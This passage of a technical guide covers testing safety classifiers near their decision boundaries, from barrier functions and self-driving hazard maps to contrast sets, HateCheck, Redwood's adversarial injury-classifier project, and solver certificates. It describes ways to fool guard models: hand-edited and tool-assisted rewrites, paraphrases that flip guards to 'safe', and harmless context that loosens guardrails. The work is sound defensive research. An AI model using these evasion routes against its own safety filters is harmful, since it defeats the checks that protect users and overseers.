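| Bisection | Labels | One or a few per line | Known pairs of safe and unsafe samples, and finishing other searches |
| Linearised step | Score and gradient | One or a few per starting point | A quick first pass over many samples |
| Projected gradient | Score and gradient | One or a few per starting point, or several per step when it follows the simulator's margin | Inputs with many variables |
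| Boundary walk | Labels | One per walk, or up to one per query when each point must be a real error | Classifiers whose score is hidden |
| Randomised local search | All weights | One or a few per starting point | Networks with misleading gradients |
| Genetic search | Score | About one per candidate | Mixed types of variables, and simulators without gradients |

When labels are hard to obtain, the tester can use the classifier for most of the search and query the label source only for points that the classifier labels safe.

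### A critic for a learned barrier function

Two published systems build these methods into larger designs. One searches along the learned boundary for the point where the error is largest. In the braking example, the error at a point on the learned boundary is the gap up to the true boundary. A search that starts at 22 m/s, where the gap is 0.9 m, can follow the learned boundary down to 20 m/s, where the gap is 2.5 m. A search that starts at 27 m/s moves up to 30 m/s. A search that starts at 25 m/s, where the two boundaries touch, doesn't move because the gap has zero slope there. The search therefore needs many starting points.

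*Safe Control Under Input Limits with Neural Control Barrier Functions* (Liu, Liu and Dolan, 2022) used such a search to train a safety filter for a quadcopter that balances a pendulum. The filter must keep the pendulum from tipping over and the quadcopter from rolling too far. Ten numbers describe the state, and the controller sets four inputs (thrust and three torques).

A control barrier function φ gives each state a value, and the states with values of zero or less form the safe set. When the system reaches the edge of the set, the filter chooses an input that stops φ from rising. This works only if the motors are strong enough. At some states on the edge, φ may rise whatever the motors do, and the system then leaves the set. Such a state is a false safe state, because φ counts it as safe although the controller cannot keep the system inside. Liu and colleagues measure the error at a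 state x on the edge as

violation(x) = the smallest value of φ̇(x, u) over all permitted inputs u,

where φ̇ is the rate at which φ changes. If the violation is positive, every permitted input lets φ rise. The aircraft's equations make φ̇ a linear function of u, and the permitted inputs form a shape with flat sides, so the smallest value is always at a corner. The search can therefore compute the violation exactly by trying each corner.

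Training alternates between a critic, which searches for violations, and a learner, which changes φ to reduce them. The critic works as follows:

1. Collect 500 points on the edge of the safe set. Half come from the critic's previous search. For the other half, draw a point inside the set and a second point near it, and keep the place where the line between them crosses the edge.
2. Compute the gradient of the violation at each point and remove the part that leads off the edge.
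3. Take a small step in the remaining direction, then pull the point back onto the edge.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 for 20 steps and pass the worst points to the learner.

The critic can search only the edge of the set because a system that moves continuously must cross the edge to leave. With an ordinary safety classifier, inputs wrongly labelled safe can lie anywhere in the region labelled safe, so a search along the boundary alone could miss some. A digital controller also acts only at intervals, so the aircraft might cross the edge between actions. In their simulations, Liu and colleagues addressed this by making the filter act one time step early.

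After training, the researchers drew 10,000 random states on the edge of the safe set. The motors could keep the aircraft inside the set from 99.0% of them, compared with 78.7% for a barrier function whose form they had chosen by hand. The aircraft stayed inside the safe set in 99.0% to 99.6% of 5,000 simulated flights, depending on which controller the filter was correcting.

The remaining 1% is a reason to run a directed search after training as well. The average violation was 1.75, apparently counting only the states that failed. A stronger run of the critic, with 10,000 starting points and 50 steps, found a violation of 15.2, almost nine times the average. Because the critic is a local search, worse violations may exist.

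The number of starting points also affected training. With a single point at a time, training did not finish. With 50 or 100, it took 1.9 hours, and with 500 it took 11 hours because collecting the points was slow. (The paper gives the training time of the final system as about 2 hours in one place, and an average of 14 hours over five runs in another.)

The critic's labels come from the equations of motion, so it can't find errors in those equations. Liu and colleagues tested the effect of such an error by changing the aircraft's resistance to turning without updating the filter. The share of flights that stayed inside the set fell to 89% when the true resistance was twice the assumed value, and to 53% when it was five times the assumed value.

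### Mapping the hazard boundary of a self-driving car

The other system searches for the true boundary and doesn't involve a particular classifier. *Identifying the Hazard Boundary of ML-enabled Autonomous Systems Using Cooperative Co-Evolutionary Search* (Sharifi, Shin and colleagues, 2023) studies a simulated self-driving car with a neural network that detects obstacles. Some detection errors are harmless, such as when the car mistakes an animal for a pedestrian and stops. The researchers wanted to know which detection results lead to danger in which situations, so that engineers could build a monitor to intervene in time.

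Each input in their search has two parts. The first is a driving scenario with seven values, such as weather, time of day and road shape. The second is the detector's report, which has 11 values for each of up to two obstacles. The search generates these reports and feeds them to the rest of the car's software, so its results still apply after developers replace the detector. An input is unsafe if the car comes within 1.5 m of the vehicle in front.

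In this setting the boundary isn't sharp. The simulator moves pedestrians at random, and two nearly identical inputs can have different outcomes. Sharifi and colleagues therefore define the boundary by the share of unsafe inputs in a small neighbourhood, and place it where that share is 10%. For each input x, they compute a 95% confidence interval for the share from the simulations already run nearby. The fitness is

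fitness(x) = (distance from p to the farther end of the interval) / (the larger of p and 1 − p),

where p is the chosen share. Lower values are better. In their illustration, p is 5%. An input with an interval from 5% to 15% gets 0.10/0.95 = 0.105, while one with an interval from 40% to 60% gets 0.55/0.95 = 0.579. Because the formula uses the farther end, an input with few simulations near it gets a poor value even if its estimated share is exactly right.

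With 29 values to choose, an ordinary genetic search must cover a very large space. Sharifi and colleagues divide that space between two populations, one of scenarios and one of detector reports, using cooperative co-evolution. Each simulation needs both a scenario and a report, so the search pairs each scenario with several reports and each report with several scenarios. A candidate's fitness is the best value among its pairs. To limit the number of simulations, each population supplies at most three partners for the other. These are its fittest candidate and randomly chosen ones that differ enough from it and from each other.

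Each search could run up to 1,300 simulations, which took about five minutes each. The researchers compared their method with an ordinary genetic search and a random search, running each ten times. They counted the inputs near the boundary that were clearly different from one another. The table shows the average counts under the loosest of three standards of difference.

| Largest fitness counted as near the boundary | Random search | Ordinary genetic search | Co-evolution |
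|---|---|---|---|
| 0.03 | 0 | 12.0 | 0 |
| 0.05 | 0 | 37.2 | 39.6 |
| 0.10 | 0.5 | 66.7 | 166.8 |
| 0.20 | 19.0 | 94.1 | 315.4 |

Co-evolution covered much more of the boundary, but the ordinary genetic search came closer to it in the few places it explored. No method found an input with a fitness below 0.01. With a share of 10%, reaching that fitness would require an interval so narrow that a single neighbourhood would need more than 4,000 simulations, over three times the whole budget.

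Sharifi and colleagues tuned their method's settings on two standard test problems but ran the ordinary genetic search with settings recommended in the literature, and this may have widened the gap between the two methods' results. They also tested only one driving system, in city traffic. These limitations less easily explain the near-total failure of random search, which at a limit of 0.10 found an average of one input per two runs of 1,300 simulations each.

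Such a map takes a lot of computation to make, but a tester can reuse it for every later version of a monitor. The tester runs the monitor on the unsafe inputs near the boundary and records which ones it labels safe. If the monitor labels them all correctly, the tester can bisect between an unsafe input and a nearby safe one to look for errors in the gaps in the map. Each outcome may need several simulations because the simulator is random.

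## Searching near a sample when inputs are text

Text can't be changed in arbitrarily small steps the way numbers can, because a tester either replaces a word or leaves it, and replacing a single word can reverse the true label. There is usually no simulator to supply the new label, so people have to read every changed text. Testers work in two main ways. Some write small groups of similar texts in advance and settle the true labels before running any classifier on them. Others edit texts by hand while watching one classifier's score.

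### What counts as nearby

*Evaluating Models' Local Decision Boundaries via Contrast Sets* (Gardner, Basmova and colleagues, 2020) defines the local boundary around a text x as the set of all texts x′ with d(x, x′) < ε, each with its true label. A search over numerical inputs uses the same kind of region, but the paper gives no formula for the distance d. Experts instead write a text that is close to the original and means something different. Nobody can list every text in such a region, so a tester can only sample it.

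A contrast set is a sample of slightly edited versions of a text. The edits usually change the true label, so the set tests for missed changes, where the classifier's label should change but doesn't. To test for wrong flips, where the classifier's label changes but shouldn't, the tester rewords a text without changing its meaning. As with numeric inputs, the classifier can wrongly label a text safe in two ways: it can miss the change when an edit makes a safe text unsafe, or it can flip to safe when an unsafe text is reworded.

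### A minimal pair worked through

A minimal pair is two texts that differ only in the words that decide the label. *MiSCHiEF* (2026), a benchmark for matching images to captions, pairs the harmless caption "A man is drinking soda from his bottle" with a version that replaces "soda" with "gasoline". Its rules allow at most three changed words and require both sentences to be plausible.

Suppose a filter should flag any sentence in which someone is likely to get hurt. The soda sentence is safe and the gasoline sentence is unsafe. The tester can't use this pair alone to tell a good filter from one that only looks for the word "gasoline", so the tester adds two more sentences. The table shows how three crude filters would label all four.

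| Sentence | True label | Flags only violent words | Flags "gasoline" | Flags "drinking gasoline" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A man is drinking soda from his bottle. | safe | safe | safe | safe |
| A man is drinking gasoline from his bottle. | unsafe | **safe** | unsafe | unsafe |
| A man is pumping gasoline into his car. | safe | safe | **unsafe** | safe |
| A man is sipping gasoline from his bottle. | unsafe | **safe** | unsafe | **safe** |

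The original pair exposes only the filter that relies on violent words. The car sentence exposes the one that relies on "gasoline", and the reworded sentence exposes the one that relies on the exact phrase. A filter that passes all four could still rely on some other shortcut, which is why Gardner and colleagues write that contrast sets have only "negative predictive power", meaning they can show that a classifier is wrong near a text but not that it is right.

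### Scoring pairs

Pair accuracy counts a pair only if the model labels both members correctly, so it exposes a failure that accuracy on single texts hides. *DecisionPivot* (2026) points out that a model that gives the same answer to both members of every pair gets 50% of the texts right but none of the pairs. If accuracy on single texts is A, pair accuracy can be anywhere from 2A − 1 to A, so a filter that labels 90% of the texts correctly may get as few as 80% of the pairs right.

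*GuardianBench* (2026) applied this measure to models that judge whether an instruction to a robot is safe in a given scene. It has 1,512 pairs, each with one safe and one unsafe instruction for the same scene. GPT-5.2 judged both instructions correctly in 15.7% of pairs. In another 81.2%, it was right only about the safe instruction, mostly because it approved both. Its false safe rate was therefore between 81% and 84%, depending on its answers to the remaining 3.1% of pairs. Random guessing would get 25% of pairs right, so a lower score suggests a strong lean towards one label. The best model in the comparison got 43.5% of pairs right.

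The scores can help explain a failed pair. If the classifier gives the safe text a higher safety score than the unsafe one but labels both "safe", a different threshold would separate this pair, though it might get other pairs wrong. If the scores are in the wrong order, no threshold can get both right. *DecisionPivot* reports this ordering separately for this reason.

### Contrast sets for existing tests

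Gardner and colleagues wrote contrast sets for ten language datasets. Specialists, often the people who had built the original dataset, edited examples from its test set by hand. Most edits took one to three minutes, which comes to 17 to 50 hours for 1,000 examples. The researchers then tested models on both the original and the edited examples.

A model that classified film reviews as positive or negative was 93.8% accurate on the original reviews and 84.2% accurate on the edited ones. It got both versions right in 77.8% of cases. On questions about numbers in a passage, the score fell from 79.9 to 54.2. To check whether the edited texts were simply harder, the researchers tested members of their own team who hadn't written the edits. They scored 94.3% on the original film reviews and 93.9% on the edited ones, so difficulty doesn't explain the model's drop there. On one reading task, their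 score fell by 6.8 points and the model's by 15.1, so some of the model's drop there probably does come from harder questions. The method is still current, though the models tested are long out of date.

Two of their recommendations matter for a safety filter. The writers should first list the distinctions in the policy and tag each edit with the one it tests, so that the results show where the filter is weak. They should also write the edits without looking at a classifier's output, because otherwise the set fills up with one model's mistakes and is less useful for comparing models.

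Writers can also accidentally leave clues to the label. If "never" appears mostly in the safe members of the pairs, a classifier can learn the word instead of the distinction. *Scaling Laws for Safety Probes* (2026) reports that in many publicly available safety datasets, the label can be predicted from the words alone. The paper introduces six datasets of minimal pairs, each with up to a million examples. The generation process tracked words that kept turning up on one side and used them on the other side in later pairs.

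### Functional test suites

A functional test suite has a separate group of texts for each thing the classifier should be able to do. *HateCheck* (Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues, 2020) is one for hate speech. Its 29 tests are based on earlier research and interviews with 21 people at 16 organisations that deal with online hate. Eighteen tests contain different kinds of hateful text, and the other 11 contain harmless texts that resemble hateful ones. One harmless text is "I love immigrants", which differs by one word from "I hate immigrants". Others quote hate speech to condemn it, or express strong dislike of an object such as cauliflower.

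Five trained annotators labelled each of the 3,901 texts, and at least four of them agreed with the intended label on 99.4% of the texts. Röttger and colleagues removed the rest, along with every text built from the same sentence patterns, which left 3,728. They tested four models, including two commercial ones, Google Jigsaw's Perspective and Two Hat's SiftNinja. The table shows the share of texts that each commercial model labelled correctly.

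| Test | True label | Perspective | SiftNinja |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open hatred of a group | hateful | 98.6% | 7.9% |
| Hate phrased as a question | hateful | 99.3% | 9.3% |
| Praise for a group | harmless | 54.0% | 100% |
| Hateful statement negated | harmless | 3.8% | 96.2% |
| Hate quoted to condemn it | harmless | 15.6% | 79.8% |
| Dislike of an object | harmless | 95.4% | 100% |

Perspective caught nearly all the openly hateful texts but also flagged most texts that condemned hatred. SiftNinja did well on the harmless texts because it flagged very few texts overall. A test suite with only hateful or only harmless texts would have made one of these models look excellent.

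The number of texts in a test can overstate the number of independent samples. Röttger and colleagues made most of their test texts by inserting the names of seven groups into fixed sentence patterns, so the 133 negated statements apparently come from about 19 patterns.

Test suites also need rewriting for each language. *Multilingual HateCheck* (2022) covers ten languages but drops two of the original tests, one on reclaimed slurs and one on slurs that also have an innocent meaning, because most of the languages have no direct equivalents.

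The weaknesses the suite exposed in 2020 were still common years later. For *Lost in Moderation*, Hartmann, Oueslati and colleagues (2025) sent about five million queries to five commercial moderation services. The services often relied on the names of groups to predict hate speech. They missed implied hate and flagged replies that argued against hate speech.

XSTest, a common test suite for guardrail models, includes harmless prompts with alarming words. *Efficient Safety Guardrails through Latent Dual-Hypothesis Reasoning with On-Demand Trace Reconstruction* (2026) reports a false unsafe rate of 4.00% on it for a new guardrail. But public suites lose their value once developers train on them, which is one possible cause of the drop that Young measured. *HaloGuard 1.0* (2026) lists about 21,000 records under XSTest among its data sources, so a good XSTest score would be weak evidence of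 that guardrail's quality. A developer should keep at least one suite private and never train on it.

### The injury classifier: task and data

Human attackers, unlike a fixed suite, can adapt to the classifier under test. *Adversarial training for high-stakes reliability* (Ziegler, Nix and colleagues, 2022) describes a project in which Redwood Research, an AI safety research group, paid people to attack one classifier for months. The project tested whether training on deliberately found errors could make a classifier fail so rarely that it could be used where a single failure would be catastrophic.

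The researchers chose a task that ordinary people could judge. A language model received three sentences from a story and wrote a fourth. The classifier had to reject the fourth sentence if it introduced a new injury to a person or animal, or revealed that an earlier injury was worse than it had seemed. Anything at least as bad as a bruise or a cut counted as an injury, including illness and death.

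The stories came from a large archive of fan fiction. The first training set had 166,210 examples, and labellers marked about 10% of them injurious. Injuries are rarer than that in ordinary stories, so the researchers had used rules of thumb to find them. One rule matched "sliced" near a word for a weapon, with no food in the sentence. More than 100 people labelled examples as "Yes", "No" or "Unsure", and "Unsure" counted as injurious in training. Most training examples had only one labeller. The classifier was a language model with 304 million parameters, which was small even then.

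### Three rounds of attack

In each round, people or software produced injurious texts that the current classifier let through, and the researchers trained a new classifier with these texts added to the training data.

1. **Writing by hand.** Contractors typed a story and an ending into a web page that displayed the classifier's score, which was its estimated probability of injury. They could submit a text if the score was below 5% and they believed that the ending was injurious. This gave 1,492 training examples.
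2. **Paraphrasing.** GPT-3, then a leading language model, reworded the contractors' texts. The researchers kept only the versions that the classifier still let through, and collected 12,514.
3. **Rewriting with a tool.** Contractors started from an injurious text and edited it. The tool highlighted the words that most affected the score. When a contractor clicked on a word, it listed plausible substitutes, with those that lowered the score most at the top. This gave 4,904 examples.

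The tool applied part of the numerical search to text. To choose which words to highlight, it used the gradient of the score with respect to the numbers that represent each word inside the model. The gradient can't provide a replacement word, so a second language model suggested words that would fit the gap, and the tool tried each one. The contractor judged whether the text still described an injury, which no software could do. The search started from unsafe texts and looked for edits that made the classifier wrongly label them safe.

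The contractors' judgement was often wrong, or at least open to dispute. When other people labelled the training texts from each round, they marked only 46% of the handwritten ones, 21% of the paraphrases and 62% of the rewrites as injurious. The paraphrases probably had the lowest share because of how the researchers selected them. Some paraphrases no longer describe an injury, and a working classifier is more likely to let those through. The harmless texts could still serve as training examples with the correct label, but counting every text as a classifier error would have greatly overstated how many errors the attacks found.

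### Rare misses and quick finds

For the ordinary test, the researchers drew 100,033 new examples without selecting for injuries, and labellers marked 2,447 of them injurious. The original classifier missed two of these. The 95% interval for its false safe rate, calculated with the binomial method from the section on test error, runs from 0.01% to 0.30%. Ziegler and colleagues also estimated that if the classifier filtered the story model's output, an injury would get through about 3 times in 100,000. At that rate, someone reading random outputs would find about one failure in every 33,000.

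Contractors with the tool found a failure every 13 minutes on average. Even without it they needed only 20 minutes.

| | Original classifier | After all three rounds |
|---|---|---|
| Injurious test examples missed | 2 of 2,447 | 2 of 2,447 |
| False unsafe rate | 25.5% | 24.5% |
| Average time per find, with the tool | 13 minutes | 26 minutes |
| Average time per find, without the tool | 20 minutes | 44 minutes |

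Training on the attacks doubled the time it took to find each new one, with intervals of 12 to 14 minutes before and 24 to 29 minutes after. An intermediate classifier trained on the first round of attacks missed three of the test examples, and another trained on the first two rounds missed two. These differences are too small to show which classifier is better, so the ordinary test couldn't detect the improvement. The researchers removed an ordinary training example for each attack they added, so all four classifiers trained on the same number of examples.

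The later classifiers caught many of the texts that had fooled the earlier ones, but texts that fooled the final classifier worked nearly as well against the earlier ones. This suggests that most of the final classifier's errors were left over from earlier versions rather than introduced by retraining.

### The price of a strict threshold

The strict threshold contributed a lot to the low miss rate. The researchers rejected any ending if the classifier gave more than roughly a 0.2% chance that someone got hurt. At that threshold, the classifier also rejected about a quarter of the harmless endings.

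Ziegler and colleagues chose the threshold by asking people to compare filtered and unfiltered stories. They measured how often people preferred the filtered story, where 50% means equal quality, and picked the strictest threshold that kept the lower end of the 95% interval above 48%. In a final check with 5,000 story openings, the filtered versions won about 49% of the time. The strict filter reduced quality so little because the story model could write another ending, up to 100 times. A system that filters messages between people can't generate replacements, and at this threshold it would block one harmless message in four. Ziegler and colleagues caution that the result may not carry over to other kinds of text.

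### Borderline finds and worse ones

Many of the errors the contractors found later were borderline. In a typical one, a character's remark hints that she watched someone get killed the day before. The instructions encouraged this, because contractors were told to push the score as low as possible while still including an injury, and the easiest way to do that is to only hint at the injury. A misunderstanding with the labelling supplier made the problem worse. It left labellers of the ordinary test set without an "Unsure" option, and the researchers then removed that option for the test attacks for consistency. Labellers had to choose "Yes" or "No" for texts that many readers would have called unclear. They disagreed on 10.2% of the attack texts, compared with 0.4% of the ordinary ones.

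One researcher rated the severity of ten adversarial texts per classifier, without knowing which classifier each text had fooled. The texts that fooled the more heavily trained classifiers were somewhat milder. This is weak evidence, because there was only one rater and ten texts per classifier.

The ordinary test had the same problem on a smaller scale. Across all four classifiers, the misses came from four different texts. The researchers judged only one to be clearly injurious, and whether the others were depended on how one read a vague remark.

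But a researcher using the same tool found a severe failure in about an hour, a text in which a character in a peaceful garden scene unmistakably dies. The contractors had missed this kind of error for months, apparently because they kept to tactics that already got them submissions. The time it takes to find an error therefore depends on who is searching and what they are paid for. Testers should report the time to the first severe error separately from the time to any error.

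### The authors' reassessment

*Takeaways from our robust injury classifier project* (dmz, 2022), which Ziegler posted under a user name in September 2022, calls the tone of the team's first announcement "too positive" and says that the project fell well short of its aim. Random sampling still turned up failures, and retraining had not reduced their rate. After the paper came out, a colleague took about 40 minutes to build another death scene, very similar to the earlier one. The final classifier gave the new scene a 0.10% probability of injury, below even the strict threshold.

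The post also reports that the classifier had not really learned from the attacks. At an ordinary 50% threshold, it labelled more than 99% of the validation rewrites harmless, although people had marked most of the training rewrites injurious (79% according to the post, 62% according to the paper). Retraining had raised the scores of many such texts above the 0.2% threshold, but not nearly enough for the classifier to rate them as likely injuries. dmz attributes this to the small model and to having only about 6,000 adversarial examples.

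Heavily edited texts tend to look odd, and dmz suspects that the classifier had learned to be wary of that oddness, so some of the measured gain may not have been robustness. This would also explain why later classifiers caught so many of the older attacks, which the paper had counted as a good sign. A tester can check for this by holding out adversarial examples from people who used different tactics, or by cleaning up the odd wording and seeing whether the classifier still catches the injury.

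dmz would have changed several things. Contractors should have earned more for severe errors than for low scores. The team updated the classifier only once while the contractors were using the tool, so people could repeat the same trick for weeks, and retraining after every small batch would have forced them to find new ones. The task itself was also a poor fit for the team's wider aim, since the classifier could fail simply because it didn't understand a sentence. dmz doesn't count the project as proof that the approach fails, because too much in its execution could have been better.

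### What later work adds

Readers of the post asked whether a more capable model would have caught the death scene. Quintin Pope commented that GPT-3 missed it when asked directly but found it when told to go through the text step by step. Nate Thomas of Redwood replied that this was unsurprising, because the text had come from an attack on a different model. He argued that the relevant measure is how long the same people, using the same tool, would need to find an error in the new model. His objection applies whenever a new classifier does well on errors collected from an old one.

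*Scaling Laws for Safety Probes* gives some support to dmz's view that the classifier was too small. It finds that larger models need fewer labelled examples to reach their lowest error on its minimal pairs. Those pairs are fixed test sets, however, so the result doesn't show how long a larger model would withstand people who adapt to it.

Later researchers also found errors without attacking the classifier. Pinneri and Louizos (2025), in *Guarding the Meaning*, had a language model reword chatbot replies and ran six public guard models on every version. One model gave "I am sorry, I cannot answer that" a safety score of 0.98, but gave another polite refusal 0.41, which is below the threshold. This test needs no true labels, because a guard that gives different labels to two texts with the same meaning must be wrong about one.

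When a guard labeled the original reply safe with high confidence, a rewording changed the label less than 1% of the time. When it labeled the reply unsafe with high confidence, at least one rewording changed the label to "safe" for between 36% and 75% of the replies, depending on the guard. Labeling unsafe replies as safe is the dangerous error, but these rates may come from only a handful of replies, since values such as 75.00%, 60.00% and 35.71% match 3 of 4, 3 of 5 and 5 of 14. The same small language model also wrote the rewordings and checked that they kept the meaning, so some labels may have changed because the meaning did.

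Pinneri and Louizos then trained each guard to give all versions of a reply the same score. Using the average score as the target made label changes rare, but accuracy on a separate benchmark fell because the guards drifted towards labelling everything safe. A more cautious target, which leans towards the lower scores when a few versions look much safer than the rest, reduced label changes in all six guards and raised accuracy in five. The gain only partly carried over to unfamiliar styles such as legal language and pirate talk. In those styles, label changes among confidently safe replies rose from 6.5% to 10.0% in the larger Llama Guard model and from 18.9% to 26.9% in the larger Granite Guardian model.

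Surrounding text can also change a label. *RAG Makes Guardrails Brittle?* (2025) reports that placing harmless encyclopedia articles alongside a query made guardrails more likely to label it "safe", whether or not it was. The researchers don't know whether the guardrails associate an encyclopedic style with safety or default to "safe" when the input is longer. A tester can check for this effect by running each minimal pair both alone and inside a longer harmless document of the kind the filter will receive in use.

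## Proving that no label changes nearby, and what the proof leaves open

When a search finds no errors, a better search might still find some. For certain classifiers, a tester can settle the question with a solver, which works directly on the network's equations and either proves that no input within a chosen distance changes the label or returns an input that does. The proof, called a certificate, covers every input in that region. But it applies only to the classifier's label, and the true label may still change within the region.

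### Turning a network into equations

Many networks consist of rectified linear units, or ReLUs. Each unit computes a weighted sum ẑ of its inputs and outputs z = max(ẑ, 0). The classifier in the braking example is a small network of this kind, because two ReLUs reproduce its learned boundary exactly:

L(v) = v − 2.5 + 2·max(v − 10, 0) + 2·max(v − 20, 0).

Below 10 m/s, both units output zero, which leaves v − 2.5. Between 10 and 20 m/s, one unit adds 2v − 20, which gives 3v − 22.5. Above 20 m/s, the other unit also adds 2v − 40, which gives 5v − 62.5.

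An optimisation solver can handle weighted sums directly because they are linear, but the maximum is not. Venzke and Chatzivasileiadis therefore give each unit a switch r, which must be 0 or 1, and replace the maximum with four linear conditions:

z ≥ 0, z ≥ ẑ, z ≤ u·r, z ≤ ẑ − l·(1 − r).

Here l and u are lower and upper limits on ẑ, computed in advance. When r = 0, the third condition forces z to 0. When r = 1, the fourth gives z ≤ ẑ, which together with z ≥ ẑ means z = ẑ. The result is a mixed-integer linear program, an optimisation problem with linear conditions in which some variables must be whole numbers.

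A network with n units has up to 2ⁿ settings of its switches, so the solver avoids trying them all. It first lets the switches take fractional values, which makes the problem easy to solve and gives a bound on the answer. It then fixes switches one at a time and discards any branch whose bound rules out a better answer. Tight limits l and u speed this up, and they sometimes determine a switch's setting before the solver starts. For speeds between 18.75 and 21.25 m/s, for example, v − 10 is always positive, so the solver only has to set the switch for v − 20.

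### Two questions for the solver

The tester can check whether the label can change within a radius ε of a sample. If the sample is labelled safe, the solver computes the lowest score within that radius, and if that score is above the threshold, the label cannot change there. The tester can also find the smallest change that flips the label by having the solver minimise ε subject to the label being different.

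Venzke and Chatzivasileiadis measure distance by the largest change in any one input, because this keeps the problem linear. For the car at 20 m/s and 45 m from the obstacle, the score within ε is lowest at the highest speed and shortest distance, where it equals 7.5 − 6ε. When ε = 1, the lowest score is 1.5, so the label is "safe" throughout the region. The smallest change that flips the label is 1.25.

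Which errors a tester finds depends on whether the search is for the highest score within a radius or the smallest change that flips the label. Suppose the search starts from the unsafe state at 24 m/s and 41 m. Within a radius of 3, the state with the highest score is 21 m/s and 44 m. The classifier labels it safe, but the car needs 44.1 m to stop. Within a radius of 4, the highest score is at 20 m/s and 45 m, which is safe. A tester who checked only that state would judge the flip correct and miss the error at 21 m/s and 44 m, which is also within the radius. Searching for the smallest change avoids this by returning the state at the edge of the region labelled safe, 21.25 m/s and 43.75 m, where the car needs 45.2 m to stop.

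### A power-grid classifier

Venzke and Chatzivasileiadis asked these questions about classifiers for several test grids. The smallest grid has nine buses, or connection points, with three generators, a wind farm and a varying load. An operating point is safe if the grid stays within its limits after losing any one of six lines. They simulated 10,000 points and trained a network with three layers of 50 units. It was 98.3% accurate on 1,500 test points, labeling 11 unsafe points safe and 15 safe points unsafe.

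They also trained a version in which 80% of the weights were zero. This lowered accuracy by half a percentage point but made the proofs much faster.

| | All weights in use | 80% of weights set to zero |
|---|---|---|
| Test accuracy, 9-bus grid | 98.3% | 97.8% |
| False safe labels among 1,174 unsafe test points | 11 | 15 |
| Average time to find the smallest flip near a sample | 5.5 seconds | 0.3 seconds |
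| Time to find the region labelled safe around zero output and load | 473 seconds | 2.1 seconds |
| Time for one question on a 162-bus grid | no answer after 50 minutes | 22 seconds |

The search for adversarial inputs used the network with fewer weights. For every test point, the solver searched within a given radius for a point that the network labelled differently, and a grid calculation supplied the true label of any point it returned. When each input could change by up to 1% of its range, the solver found a mislabelled point near 1.3% of the test points, in addition to the 2.2% of test points that the network already mislabelled. With changes of up to 10%, the share was 2.9%. The true shares may be higher because the solver returned only one point per test point. As with the car, the network may have labelled that point correctly but mislabelled another nearby.

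The researchers then ran the same search around the 8,500 training points and added the 1,152 adversarial inputs it found, correctly labelled, to the training data. After retraining, test accuracy rose from 97.8% to 99.5%. The share of test points with a wrong flip nearby fell from 1.3% to 0.7% at the smaller radius and from 2.9% to 0.9% at the larger one.

These totals combine false safe and false unsafe labels. The paper prints three adversarial inputs in full, all from a 14-bus grid, and in each a correct "safe" turns into a false "unsafe", which is the less dangerous error. (It gives the size of the change as 1% for two of them, but the printed coordinates differ by 2.5%.)

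Another of the paper's results does reveal a false safe label. On the 162-bus grid, the researchers started from zero generation, which is unsafe, and found that the nearest point labelled safe was 65.2% of each input's range away. This grid model is simple enough that they could also compute the exact distance to the nearest truly safe point, which was 66.2%. The point at 65.2% is closer than any truly safe point, so its "safe" label must be false, though the paper treats the two figures as reasonably close.

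The solver must also be restricted to possible inputs. On the 9-bus grid, the researchers used it to find the highest wind output at which the network would still label some operating point safe. The true limit is 92.5% of the wind farm's capacity. The solver at first returned 97.4% for one network and 99.1% for the other, at points where the remaining generator would have had to absorb nearly all the wind power. Once the researchers required generation to match consumption within that generator's limits, the results fell to 90.3% and 89.0%.

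A proof can also confirm that a classifier is fragile. On a harder problem with the 162-bus grid, where the network was only 90.5% accurate, input changes of 0.1% were enough to wrongly flip the label for 4.2% of the test points.

### When the certified label is wrong

The certificate for the car at 20 m/s and 45 m holds for every change smaller than 1.25 in either variable. But the bisection from this state showed that the true label changes at 0.98, so false safe states make up 3.7% of the certified region's area. In the worst of them, a car that brakes immediately still hits the obstacle at almost 4 m/s. The proof is still valid, because it establishes only that the classifier's label is constant, not that it is correct.

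The 9-bus network with fewer weights has the same problem. It provably outputs "safe" whenever all four inputs are below 32.7% of their range, but the researchers estimated from heavy sampling of the grid model that the truly safe region ends at 31.7%.

A certificate guarantees correct labels only if the sample's own label is correct and the radius is smaller than the sample's distance to the true boundary. When Venzke and Chatzivasileiadis introduce the method, they state their assumption that the operator already knows the system stays safe within ε. For images, no formula gives the distance to the true boundary, and researchers have certified classifiers at radii well beyond it.

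Tramèr and colleagues tested one such classifier. Its developers had proved that it keeps the correct label on at least 87% of test images of handwritten digits when each pixel changes by up to 0.4, on a scale where black is 0 and white is 1. Changes that large can turn one digit into another. To find examples, Tramèr and colleagues searched for the training image of a different digit that was most similar to each test image, allowing for small shifts and rotations, and then moved the test image towards it within the permitted limit. They did not use the classifier in this search.

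They altered 100 images in this way, and people saw a different digit in 37 of them. The classifier kept its original label on 96, and its labels matched people's on only 63 (the paper's introduction gives this figure as 60%). One of the researchers also altered 50 images by hand. The classifier's labels matched people's on 12% of those, close to the 10% expected from guessing among ten digits.

Training a network to resist larger changes made it miss more of these changes in the true label. Of the images that people relabelled after pixel changes of up to 0.3, an ordinary network gave the new label to 33%, while a network adversarially trained for changes of that size gave it to none. The training data did not expose the problem because they contained too few similar images of different digits. Adding rotated and shifted images to the data helped, but the networks trained for large changes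 still did worse than the ordinary one.

A tester can check whether a certified region crosses the true boundary by comparing its radius with the distance from its centre to the nearest sample with the opposite true label. If that sample lies inside the region, the classifier mislabels either it or the sample at the centre. Passing the check proves little, because the true boundary may be much closer to the centre than the nearest known sample is.

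Where a formula gives the true label, the tester can include it in the solver's problem. In the braking example, the solver then looks for the highest score among states with d ≤ v²/10. A solver that accepts squared terms returns 2.5, the largest gap between the two boundaries, which proves that a threshold of 2.5 would leave no false safe state in the range. In the simplified grid model, a point is unsafe when any line or generator exceeds its limit. Each of these conditions is linear, and the tester could check them one at a time. The proof still depends on the formula, so if the braking rate is wrong, the result might not hold for the real car.

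### Boxes around harmful text

Nobody has such a formula for text, and distance is a poor guide to whether the meaning has changed. Kezins, Ekka and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Red-Teaming*, a paper from May 2026, avoid both problems by working inside the model. A text guardrail built on a language model turns each text into a long list of numbers, called activations, and its last step computes

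score = σ(w₁x₁ + … + w_d x_d + b), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)).

Here x is the list of activations, and w and b are learned. A score above the threshold means "harmful", so harmful text that scores below it is wrongly labeled safe.

The researchers ran 10,000 harmful records through the guardrail and drew a box around their activations, so that each number xᵢ had a lower limit lᵢ and an upper limit uᵢ. They first rotated the axes to make the box fit more tightly, which doesn't affect the score. The lowest score in the box then needs no search. The function σ always rises with its input, and each term of the sum depends on one number only, so the lowest sum is

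z_min = Σ min(wᵢlᵢ, wᵢuᵢ) + b.

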